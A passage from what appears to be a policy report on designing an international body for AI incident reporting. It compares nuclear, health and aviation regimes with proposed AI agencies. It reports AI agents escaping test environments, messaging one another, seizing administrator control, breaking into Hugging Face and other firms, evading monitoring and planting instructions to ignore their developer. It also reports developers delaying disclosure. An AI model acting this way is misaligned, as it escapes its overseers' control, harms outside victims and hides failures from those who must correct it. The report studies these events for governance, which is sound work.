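The IAEA can also request a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate, but it has rarely done so. In February 1993 it asked to visit two sites in North Korea that it suspected of storing undisclosed nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors did not get in. Even the strongest verification powers in this field depend on the state's consent or pressure from other governments.

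The IAEA does send safety experts to nuclear plants, as a service separate from safeguards. It has carried out 227 reviews of operational safety in more than 40 years, according to its safety review for 2025. It also keeps staff at Ukraine's five nuclear sites during the war to report on safety and security. These missions are closer than safeguards to what most people would want from an AI inspector after an accident, but they cannot enter without an invitation.

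Keeping incident reporting separate from safeguards can help reports continue during a dispute over inspections, as Iran's case illustrates. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board asked the director general to report on Iran's safeguards before each of its quarterly meetings (IAEA, 2026). Iran's nuclear regulator nevertheless continued to use the public events website. On 4 April 2026 it reported that a projectile had struck near the Bushehr power plant that day. Iran had an obvious interest in publicising attacks on its territory, but neighbouring countries needed the information regardless of the dispute, and a single office for both purposes might not have received it.

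### What carries over to AI

Several parts of the IAEA's practice could also work for AI incidents. Governments could name 24-hour contact points, send a short notice before a full account, and split reports into a factual part and a restricted narrative. They could also share technical lessons among specialists, separately from enforcement. None of this would require inspectors, but a state could still conceal an incident, as the ruthenium case suggests.

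These practices depend on national authorities learning of events. In nuclear power, a regulator licenses each plant and can order the operator to report and explain a fault. The IAEA's systems then pass on what the regulator knows. The American government has no equivalent authority over frontier AI companies, so even a binding treaty modelled on the 1986 Convention would not have ensured that the government learned about OpenAI's agents in time to notify anyone.

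Safeguards are the hardest part of the IAEA's system to reproduce for AI. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, the store contains a kilogram less, but an AI model is a file that can be copied without removing anything, and the copy works as well as the original. Some proposals for AI agencies concentrate on specialised computer chips because they are physical and countable. However, a complete count of OpenAI's chips would not have revealed that agents were leaving one another messages in May.

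Nuclear reactors are also few and conspicuous. There are more than 400 in about 30 countries, and a government can list every one. Frontier model training is even more concentrated, so a register of the companies that do it would be feasible. But failures can happen wherever people use the models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 without registering.

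Other countries can also detect radiation independently. Sweden learned of Chernobyl from its own instruments while the Soviet government had said nothing. By contrast, OpenAI's agents left no trace outside the company's network until they reached the internet, and even then an outsider would have needed to recognise their traffic among everything else there. Hugging Face detected them because they broke into its systems, when they were already causing harm.

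The 1986 Convention requires governments to notify countries that "are or may be physically affected" by a nuclear accident. Wind and water carry the radioactive material, so officials can get some idea of which countries those are from a weather forecast. Escaped AI agents can reach a server on another continent as easily as one next door. A duty to notify only the affected countries would have left OpenAI's investigators to work out, after the damage, which countries those were.

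## Which proposed international AI agencies would monitor incidents?

Proposals for an international AI agency cover company inspections and limits on the most powerful models in detail but barely address incidents. None of the four academic designs compared below includes an office for incident reports. The closest match is a 2023 proposal for an organisation that could share information about emerging risks with national regulators. A draft treaty of 2025 requires states to report some things that go wrong, but these reports trigger a halt and are not used to share lessons.

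### Political calls for an "IAEA for AI"

One of the best-known calls for such an agency is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, including OpenAI's own. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them. The statement does not mention incidents. It would require companies to let inspectors in, but not to tell the agency when something had gone wrong.

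The threshold would also have excluded most incidents from the agency's remit. Altman and his co-founders wanted to exempt weaker models, and they thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Voice-cloning fraud and bad medical advice from chatbots would therefore have been left to national governments. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified, depending on where governments set the threshold.

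Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) presented this as support for the AI executives' idea. In the remarks Xinhua quoted, Guterres did not mention incidents or say whether he meant the IAEA's safeguards or its safety work. He announced plans for what became the Advisory Body, which decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency.

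In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The statement mentions neither an agency nor incidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a ban could work.

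The 2023 calls for an international AI agency did not include incident reporting. In 2026, Altman and Amodei at the Security Council, and the British prime minister, have mostly called for incident reporting without proposing an agency.

### Standards and certification

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, drew up a list of jobs that international institutions might do. The eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio. They listed eight functions:

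- conducting or supporting safety research
- building consensus on opportunities and risks
- developing frontier AI
- distributing access to it
- setting safety norms and standards
- helping countries apply those standards
- monitoring compliance
- controlling inputs such as chips

Ho and colleagues' list does not include incident reporting, even though accidents and misuse are a large part of their paper's case for international action. They call the list "not exhaustive", so they may not have considered it.

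Ho and colleagues grouped the functions into four possible bodies, of which the Advanced AI Governance Organization is the most like the IAEA. It would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The lightest form of monitoring would be self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement. For AI, they point to proposals that developers register their training runs, the computations that produce a model. The organisation could go further and check each country's regulation, or even inspect data centres, but Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. Countries that stayed out could lose access to AI technology or computing power, and other states could refuse to import their AI.

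Even a complete and accurate register of training runs would have revealed nothing about the Hugging Face break-in. Such a register records what a company plans to build, and OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing what it had already built.

Two of the other bodies come closer to monitoring incidents. The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for policymakers, much as the Panel does now. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies to spread access to advanced AI. It might also use its own models for protective purposes, including "identifying misuse or failures of deployed systems", which would let it detect incidents without waiting for reports. However, Ho and colleagues mention this only in passing, and it would not detect failures inside a company's test environment.

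*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a certification scheme in much more detail. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. It would develop minimum standards with national regulators, then check that each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Other countries could refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, or to sell that country specialised chips. The scheme borrows from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards.

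Companies would deal mainly with their own national regulator. Under the licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer would submit details of any planned model whose training would exceed a threshold such as 10²⁴ arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Data centre operators would report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes. The rules include no similar duty to report an escape or a near miss. The closest the proposal comes to an incident function is a remark that the organisation could "collect and share information about emerging AI risks", as the aviation and shipping agencies do.

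Incident reporting would nevertheless fit this design better than the others. The organisation could make a working national reporting system a condition of certification, which would give the United States a reason to create the federal office it lacks. The organisation would only need to establish that an American regulator could demand OpenAI's logs, without reading them itself. Trager and colleagues keep company information with national regulators because an international body that held it could leak trade secrets or dangerous techniques to rival states. If a country could not afford its own regulator, the organisation could monitor companies there directly at the government's request.

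There is some evidence that pressure of this kind changes laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. They add that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess. An AI organisation could have the same difficulty, since a country can pass a reporting law and still receive few reports.

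The pressure would also be weaker against countries where it mattered most, such as the United States. A small country's airlines need to land in the United States and Europe, so a ban hurts that country far more than those imposing it. In AI, if the United States had no incident-reporting law, governments whose companies depend on American models would find it painful to refuse those models for that reason.

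Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later made a more direct case for international incident monitoring in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024). They compared nine policy areas, considering whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could move to escape regulation, whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They found strong benefits from international action in five areas: incident monitoring, oversight of computing providers, content provenance, model evaluations and risk management. The paper ranks subjects for cooperation but does not design an agency or specify what should happen after a report arrives.

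### A single laboratory

Dennis had earlier co-written a much more radical proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would give one international institution a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training models above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and would require cloud computing companies to block larger runs. *Taking control* (2023) includes the same consortium and a global cap on computing power in a package of policies to prevent human extinction.

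MAGIC would have no role in monitoring incidents. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a lower threshold above which training runs would be subject to "stringent reporting" and regular audits by national authorities, but they do not say whether companies would have to report accidents.

The omission matters more inside the consortium than outside it, because if MAGIC were the only developer of frontier AI, every serious failure during development would happen there. MAGIC would need to be able to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities, but it would be judging its own work. Its scientists would work in separate groups and sign non-disclosure agreements, and could be imprisoned for breaking them. The consortium would vet research before sharing it, even with member countries.

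Hausenloy and colleagues want this secrecy for a good reason, to stop dangerous techniques from spreading. But a scientist who saw agents escape from a test would have no obvious way to tell a member government. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight" of the technology, and it is hard to see how governments could provide that without hearing about failures.

Andrea Miotti developed the idea further with other colleagues in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan calls for a multinational laboratory for research, an international commission to set and enforce limits, and a tribunal for disputes. The commission would at least give the laboratory an outside supervisor.

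### A treaty against superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most developed reporting duties of the four designs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence, and want to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which they think could take decades. All countries could join the coalition, but the United States and China would control the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

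Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit by mid-2025. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to report it to the Technical Body and give supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve it in writing. Smaller runs would need no report.

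Two of the training rules concern events that an incident-reporting system might also cover. If monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can pause that run or a whole class of runs. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it until the Technical Body allows it to resume.

Neither rule creates a general duty to report incidents. People could keep using existing models, and if one of those models broke into a company's systems, the training rules would not require anyone to report the break-in. The Technical Body's planned divisions cover areas such as chips, research controls and technical reviews. None covers incidents, though the Director-General could add a division for them.

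Had the treaty been in force, OpenAI almost certainly could not have trained the models that attacked Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues could fairly argue that preventing such models is better than collecting reports about them. Their draft also includes a way to respond quickly to new dangers, which most reporting systems lack. The Director-General could tighten the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

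The table compares these bodies with the agency that the Advisory Body considered in 2024.

| Body | Incident function | Source of reports | Powers | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like authority (OpenAI) | None mentioned | Not specified; the agency would inspect and audit | Inspect, audit, test and restrict deployment | Not specified |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | None listed | Possibly self-reports on compliance | Set standards and perhaps monitor compliance | Ideally all countries, perhaps starting with a small group |
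| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Could share information on emerging risks | Companies report to national regulators | Certify countries, whose trading partners enforce the standards | All states, perhaps starting with a small group |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | None | Data centres could disclose large training runs | Sole right to develop advanced AI | Open to all states, with narrower access to research |
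| Coalition Technical Body (Scher and colleagues) | Reports of forbidden training runs; pauses over worrying behaviour | States, inspectors and whistleblowers | Approve, monitor and pause training | All states, with the United States and China in control |
| Agency considered by the Advisory Body | Receive and investigate incident reports | Not specified | Monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement | Not specified |

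### Lessons or evidence

The designs differ in how they would use a report. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could share information about emerging risks, which would help regulators improve their standards. Under the draft treaty, a report is evidence of a breach and leads to a halt, which gives the sender a reason to withhold it.

A state could face serious consequences for honestly reporting an accidental breach of the treaty's training limits. Under the treaty's definitions, unauthorised development that breaks these limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If engineers miscalculate and exceed a limit, their government must report the run, and that report provides evidence of what the treaty presumes to be an attempt to build a forbidden technology. The other parties can respond first with diplomacy and economic sanctions,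 then escalate to disrupting the work. The presumption would be useful against a state that was cheating, because that state would also claim to have made a mistake. But it gives a state that did make a mistake a strong reason to stop the run without reporting it.

Suppose an agency halts a company's work whenever it learns of an escape, at a cost *H* to the company, and adds a penalty *F* if the company tried to hide it. If the agency has a probability *p* of discovering a hidden escape, hiding one costs the company *p* × (*H* + *F*) on average, while reporting it costs *H*. A company that considers only these costs will report if reporting costs less, so *F* has to be greater than *H* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

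If a halt costs $100 million, the penalty for hiding the escape must exceed $900 million when the chance of discovery is one in ten, or $100 million when it is one in two.

Real companies also care about their reputation, and their employees may refuse to keep a secret. Even so, the calculation suggests that an enforcement agency would tend to lose reports of near misses, which can arrive before the harm. Outsiders had little chance of learning about the near miss of 5 July unless OpenAI told them. Only later, when agents had broken into Hugging Face, was there a victim who could notice and complain.

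Fear of a halt can also affect what a company writes down. Engineers who expect an inspector to read their notes may describe an alert vaguely or discuss it only in person. This leaves less information for the company's own investigators and for any agency that later receives a report.

Governments have similar reasons not to report incidents. Under a certification scheme, a regulator that reports a serious failure gives other countries grounds to restrict its industry's exports. Trager and colleagues describe how quickly countries can impose restrictions in aviation. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a charter flight from the airport crashed in the Sinai desert. Other governments can take such a decision into account when making their own. A government could hide an AI near miss much more easily than a plane crash.

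The same paper notes that one major AI failure could frighten investors and turn the public against the technology everywhere, as nuclear accidents did. Trager and colleagues see this as a reason for companies to support strong international rules, but it also gives each company a reason to hope its own failures stay private.

Despite these incentives, an agency may need to do more than collect lessons. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after the near miss of 5 July. An authority that could pause the tests might have prevented the break-in, whereas an office without enforcement powers might have received an excellent report of the near miss and published its lessons in the autumn.

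Scher and colleagues take this argument much further. They think humanity could not recover from a failure involving superintelligence, and that governments must therefore stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. A reader who shares that view will accept losing many candid reports in exchange for a reliable halt. Losing those reports would matter more for failures on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, from which the companies recovered.

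Enforcement can also make reporting more likely. The draft treaty provides for inspectors and whistleblowers, who raise the chance of discovery and so reduce the penalty an agency needs in the calculation above. Enforcement discourages reporting most when a company's own report triggers the punishment, because the company could have avoided it by staying silent.

### How a design could separate the two

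One solution is to divide the work between levels of government. National regulators would investigate and punish companies, while the international organisation would receive information only to compare causes and improve standards. Trager and colleagues' scheme already has most of this structure. However, certification would bring the conflict back if the organisation marked countries down for having many incidents. It would be better to assess whether a country's reporting system works. The organisation should question a country with several frontier companies and no incident reports more closely than one with twenty reports.

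An international AI agency could also put incident reporting and compliance checks in separate offices. The IAEA keeps its reporting system for power plants apart from safeguards. Similarly, pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

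Removing names from reports would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a useful account of a model's escape would often reveal which company developed it. AI companies would therefore need a firm rule on how the agency could use their reports. The agency might promise not to use a report as evidence, but remain free to act on the same facts if it learned them from a victim, a whistleblower or its own inspectors. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility for anything it did wrong by reporting it.

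Protected reports are hardest to handle when the danger is still present. A protected report from OpenAI on 5 July would have come when the company was about to resume testing. If the receiving office had to keep the report confidential, it would encourage OpenAI to be candid but leave Hugging Face at risk. If the office alerted enforcers whenever it was worried, companies would soon treat it as part of the enforcement system.

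A narrow exception could help if companies knew the terms in advance. The office could ask the company to suspend the dangerous activity until it had fixed the fault, without fining it, and refer the case to the enforcers only if the company refused. OpenAI might then have lost some days of testing, which would have been far less disruptive than a general halt to its work. The exception would lower *H* in the calculation above, and so reduce the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile.

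Timing could also keep the functions apart. Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and transparency. Governments could start exchanging incident reports at that stage, before any training limit applied, so a report could not be evidence of a breach. They would have to agree from the outset that inspectors could not use these early reports once the limits took effect.

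## What mandate would the body need, and what would be reported to it?

The body would need a legal basis for asking governments to report and a test for deciding which events they report. The World Health Organization (WHO) has both for disease outbreaks. If OpenAI had told a national authority at once about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a version of the WHO's test would have called for a notification by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. The hardest choice is where to set the threshold, because a low one could bring the body thousands of reports about models misbehaving in tests, while a high one would mean it learned of most failures only after they had done harm.

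### Four ways to create the duty

| Route | What it can require of states | How long comparable cases took |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Nothing, but it can invite reports | The Panel: 22 months from the Global Digital Compact to the first report |
| New treaty | Whatever its parties accept | Early Notification Convention: six months from Chernobyl to entry into force. Chemical Weapons Convention: over a decade of talks, then four years to entry into force |
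| Protocol to a framework convention | Specific duties for states that join the protocol | Ozone: convention in 1985, protocol in 1987, in force in 1989. Climate: 1992, 1997 and 2005 |
| New task for an existing organisation | Depends on the organisation's charter | WHO's health regulations: 12 years from the call for a revision to entry into force |

If the body's mandate came from a resolution, reporting would be voluntary, as it is for the UN's register of conventional arms. More than 120 governments took part in the register in its peak year, around 2001, but participation later fell by more than half.

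How long a treaty takes to negotiate depends largely on how much it requires of governments. Governments finished the Early Notification Convention quickly, partly because the IAEA had published similar voluntary guidelines in 1985 and the Convention requires them to do little more than share information. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors into private factories, took far longer. An AI treaty limited to notification would be closer to the Early Notification Convention, although no AI incident has yet alarmed governments as Chernobyl did.

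With a framework convention, governments agree on principles first and add detailed duties in a protocol. A protocol on incidents could be added to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The convention does not cover national defence, and it exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The protocol would have to extend that scope, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

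An existing organisation can start sooner if its charter allows it. The OECD already has a reporting form and a public monitor, and its members could ask it to accept confidential reports, but reporting would be voluntary. WHO's assembly has the unusual power to adopt regulations that bind every member state that does not object by a deadline. The United States used its right to object in July 2025 to reject the latest amendments to the health regulations. WHO could not use this power for AI incidents in general, because it covers only health matters. For an AI body to have a similar power, governments would have to write an opt-out rule into its founding treaty.

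They could also combine these routes. A resolution or an OECD decision could start voluntary reporting within a year or two, and a treaty could later make part of it compulsory, much as the 1986 Convention followed the IAEA's guidelines. The first mandate could be narrow, for example covering only serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes shared reporting of such incidents among the priorities of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including the United States and China.

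### How the health regulations decide what to report

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to the European Commission. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), they began in 1969 by requiring countries to report six named diseases, and by 1981 the list had shrunk to cholera, yellow fever and plague. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in China in late 2002, it was not on the list, so China had no duty under the regulations to report it. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995. They adopted it in 2005, after SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries, and it took effect in 2007.

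The revised regulations replaced the short list with a general test. The current wording is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), which has applied to most countries since September 2025. When a report of an urgent event reaches national officials, they must be able to assess it within 48 hours. If they find it may be an emergency of international concern, Article 6 gives them 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO. They must then keep sending WHO what they learn, such as laboratory results and case numbers. WHO should therefore hear of an event within three days, not counting the time a hospital takes to tell the government.

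Annex 2 contains the test. Officials must notify a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza without further analysis. For other events they answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

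Two "yes" answers are enough to require a notification, so a government must report an unusual event that could become serious, even without proof that a disease has crossed a border or that many people are ill.

The 2024 amendments did not change the two deadlines or the four questions. They added an example to the events that officials must assess using those questions: clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. They also require WHO to pass on notifications that fall within the competence of another international organisation, whereas the older text mentioned only the IAEA. An AI body could receive such referrals, for example if someone used a model to help make a pathogen.

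Article 7 applies the same duty to unexpected events "irrespective of origin or source", so a government cannot wait until it knows whether an outbreak was natural. For cases that do not yet meet the test, Article 8 says a state should keep WHO informed and consult it. The UK government's protocol, for example, allows officials to discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease with WHO before a laboratory has confirmed it.

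### The four questions applied to the Hugging Face incident

An AI version needs only modest changes:

- Has the event caused serious harm, could it easily do so, or does the company need outside help to deal with it?
- Did the system behave in a way that its developer neither intended nor expected?
- Could the effects reach another country?
- Are other governments likely to restrict the model or service, or to demand an explanation?

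The wording about outside help comes from the guidance in Annex 2, which treats a need for external assistance as a sign of a serious event. The guidance also counts requests for information from foreign officials or the international press under the fourth question.

The table applies the questions to what people knew on each date.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Serious | Unexpected | Cross-border | Restrictions |
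|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI staff notice that agents are leaving messages and have reached the internet | No | Yes | Only on a loose reading | No |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the test can continue | No, in their judgement | Yes | Only on a loose reading | No |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has administrator-level control of a shared system | Yes | Yes | Only on a loose reading | No |
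| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and publishes an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely demands for explanations |

On a loose reading, the answer to the third question would have been yes in May, because an agent on the internet could in principle reach a computer in any country. A notification would have been due by 29 May. But the same reasoning would apply to every agent that went online without permission, so the question would do very little to distinguish local AI incidents from international ones. It is more useful for outbreaks because a virus needs a traveller or a shipment to cross a border. A stricter version for AI could require evidence that the system had acted on computers outside the developer's control or had the credentials to do so.

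Under that stricter wording, the events first met the test on 5 July. Agents had taken control of an internal system, which could easily have led to serious harm, and OpenAI needed another company, JFrog, to repair the flaw. If OpenAI had reported to a national authority the same day, that authority would have had until 7 July to assess the event and until 8 July to notify the international body. That body might then have asked why OpenAI had resumed testing on 7 July.

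This is a favourable calculation, because it assumes that staff would have recognised the importance of what they had found, unlike on 27 June. It also assumes that OpenAI would have told the government immediately, and existing laws allow much longer. California gives companies 15 days for most reportable incidents. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, and the European code of practice allows five days for a cybersecurity breach. If these laws had covered the near miss, a national authority using its full three days could have notified as late as:

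- 11 July with a 72-hour deadline for the company, the day the break-in began
- 13 July with a five-day deadline, the last day of the break-in
- 23 July with a 15-day deadline, two days after OpenAI went public

An international rule that requires states to report incidents quickly is of little use unless national rules require companies to report quickly too. The founding text would therefore need to set reporting deadlines for both companies and states.

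A notification could also have started with Hugging Face, the victim. By 16 July the company knew that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. Those facts satisfy the first two questions, and a national authority could have sent a notification by 19 July without knowing the source. That would have been too late to stop the intrusion, but a day before OpenAI made the connection. An international rule should therefore let victims' reports start the process.

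### Which country has to notify?

The health regulations make each state responsible for events "within its territory", but an AI incident can involve a developer in one country, a tester in another and a victim in a third. In August the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by American models during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google did not tell the public for nearly two months.

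Requiring only one government to report would leave gaps. The developer's government can demand the logs but may not know about a victim abroad, whose own government knows about the damage but not the cause. The health regulations address a similar problem by also requiring states to tell WHO, as far as practicable, about risks outside their territory when they detect imported or exported cases. An AI rule could give the main duty to the country where the developer is based and a second duty to any country where someone finds the effects. This could produce duplicate reports, but that would be a minor drawback.

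The Australian case illustrates the need. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The case would have met the stricter test on the day of discovery, because the agent's behaviour was unexpected and the affected system was abroad.

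### Tens of thousands of incidents

The number of reports a body would receive depends on what counts as a reportable incident. In September, *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. By October, James Dempsey had repeated the figure in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, citing an account of "tens of thousands of incidents" of misaligned behaviour.

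These cases vary widely. Mills lists escapes from test environments, hijacked websites, attempts to avoid monitoring, and models that gave themselves new instructions. The figure covers both internal tests and real use, and it includes failed attempts. Some cases came from tests in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Under the OECD's definitions, many would be hazards at most, and an attempt that failed inside a secure test might not count as a hazard.

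Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, on tasks the company had designed to be unsolvable without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would yield 3,000 attempts. If the body published only totals, a company that ran twice as many tests would appear twice as dangerous.

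No international office with a small staff could investigate tens of thousands of separate reports. The nuclear industry's reporting system for power plants receives about 80 reports a year. NASA's system for American aviation handles roughly 100,000, but most come from pilots and others who use a familiar form to report a familiar kind of problem. AI companies could instead report most episodes as regular statistics, giving the number of each type and the number of runs. Press-based databases lack the number of runs, which is needed to calculate how often each type of episode occurs.

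The urgent channel could then be reserved for a few dozen cases a year. Annex 2 could serve as a model, since it combines a short list of diseases that states must always report with a general test for everything else. An AI list might include an agent breaking into an outside organisation's systems, an unauthorised party obtaining a frontier model's files, and an agent taking control of the systems used to monitor it. These are clear enough for a duty officer to recognise at night. Experts would have to review the list regularly, because the next serious failure may not be on it, just as SARS was not on the list of notifiable diseases in 2002.

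### A threshold set too high

The EU AI Act has the opposite problem. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD's definition of an incident includes any harm to property, however minor, while the Act requires the harm to be serious. The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

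The Hugging Face break-in is close to the boundary of what must be reported. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, who cite their analysis, point out that the break-in killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably caused neither a violation of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding, and a company with less interest in good relations with Brussels could challenge that interpretation in court. The AI Office judged OpenAI's own disclosure of the break-in insufficient.

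Commentators also disagree over whether the Act covers testing before release. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts pre-market testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. The Hugging Face incident involved a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the research prototype, and it included a break-in at another company. An incident that involved only an unreleased model and did no damage outside its developer would be harder to bring within the Act.

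OpenAI disclosed an incident of roughly that kind in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Nobody outside the company appears to have been harmed. Other developers and their regulators would still want to know about the incident, because a model that carries such instructions from one stage of a task to the next could become harder to control.

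### Near misses and laboratory incidents

The health regulations avoid part of the European difficulty because they define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Under the guidance in Annex 2, a risk can be significant even when officials have found very few or no human cases. A duty modelled on the regulations would therefore cover near misses without a separate rule.

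GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through disclosures by companies, victims and government testers, and through independent research, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

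Developers test models to find bad behaviour, and a duty to report all of it could discourage the most demanding tests. A workable rule would exempt behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as its effects stayed inside the test environment. An escape attempt that the barriers stopped would appear in the statistics. If a model got through a barrier the developer was relying on, the developer would have to assess the event against the four questions, whether or not it did any damage. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to assess its agents' internet access in May, though it might reasonably have decided that the event did not yet require a notification.

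The body could offer consultations on doubtful cases, like those in Article 8 of the health regulations. A national authority could describe the May messages in confidence and ask whether other countries had seen anything similar. This would let the body use voluntary reports alongside compulsory ones, a combination that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also considers.

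Under OpenAI's own voluntary procedure, according to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a case, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other companies or organisations can take longer, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice first. It makes sense to publish these cases last, since a victim may need time to repair its systems, but warnings about them would need to come first because cases with outside victims are the most urgent. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

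### Military systems

Governments are unlikely to accept a duty to report failures of their weapons. The health regulations have no general military exemption, but the United States declared when it accepted them that it would not consider notification of a risk outside its own territory practicable if notifying would undermine the ability of American forces to operate effectively. At the same time, it insisted that the regulations cover the accidental or deliberate release of biological, chemical and radiological materials.

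An AI body could similarly distinguish between a system and its effects. Governments would not have to report on systems under military command, but if such a system escaped and damaged civilian computers abroad, they would have to report the damage and any steps foreign operators could take to protect themselves. They could leave out the system's purpose and design. This would reveal less than a full report, though a government might still refuse to report the damage if doing so would expose a secret operation.

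Resolution 79/325 limits the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain, so a reporting office attached to either would probably inherit that limit. Even then, the office should accept reports of incidents whose source nobody has identified. Otherwise a victim would have to prove that an intrusion was civilian before anyone could help, which Hugging Face could not have done on 16 July. Data protection law already works this way. In the United Kingdom and the EU, a personal data breach is defined by a failure of security, so companies may have to report one even when no human attacker was responsible, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

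### The OECD's form

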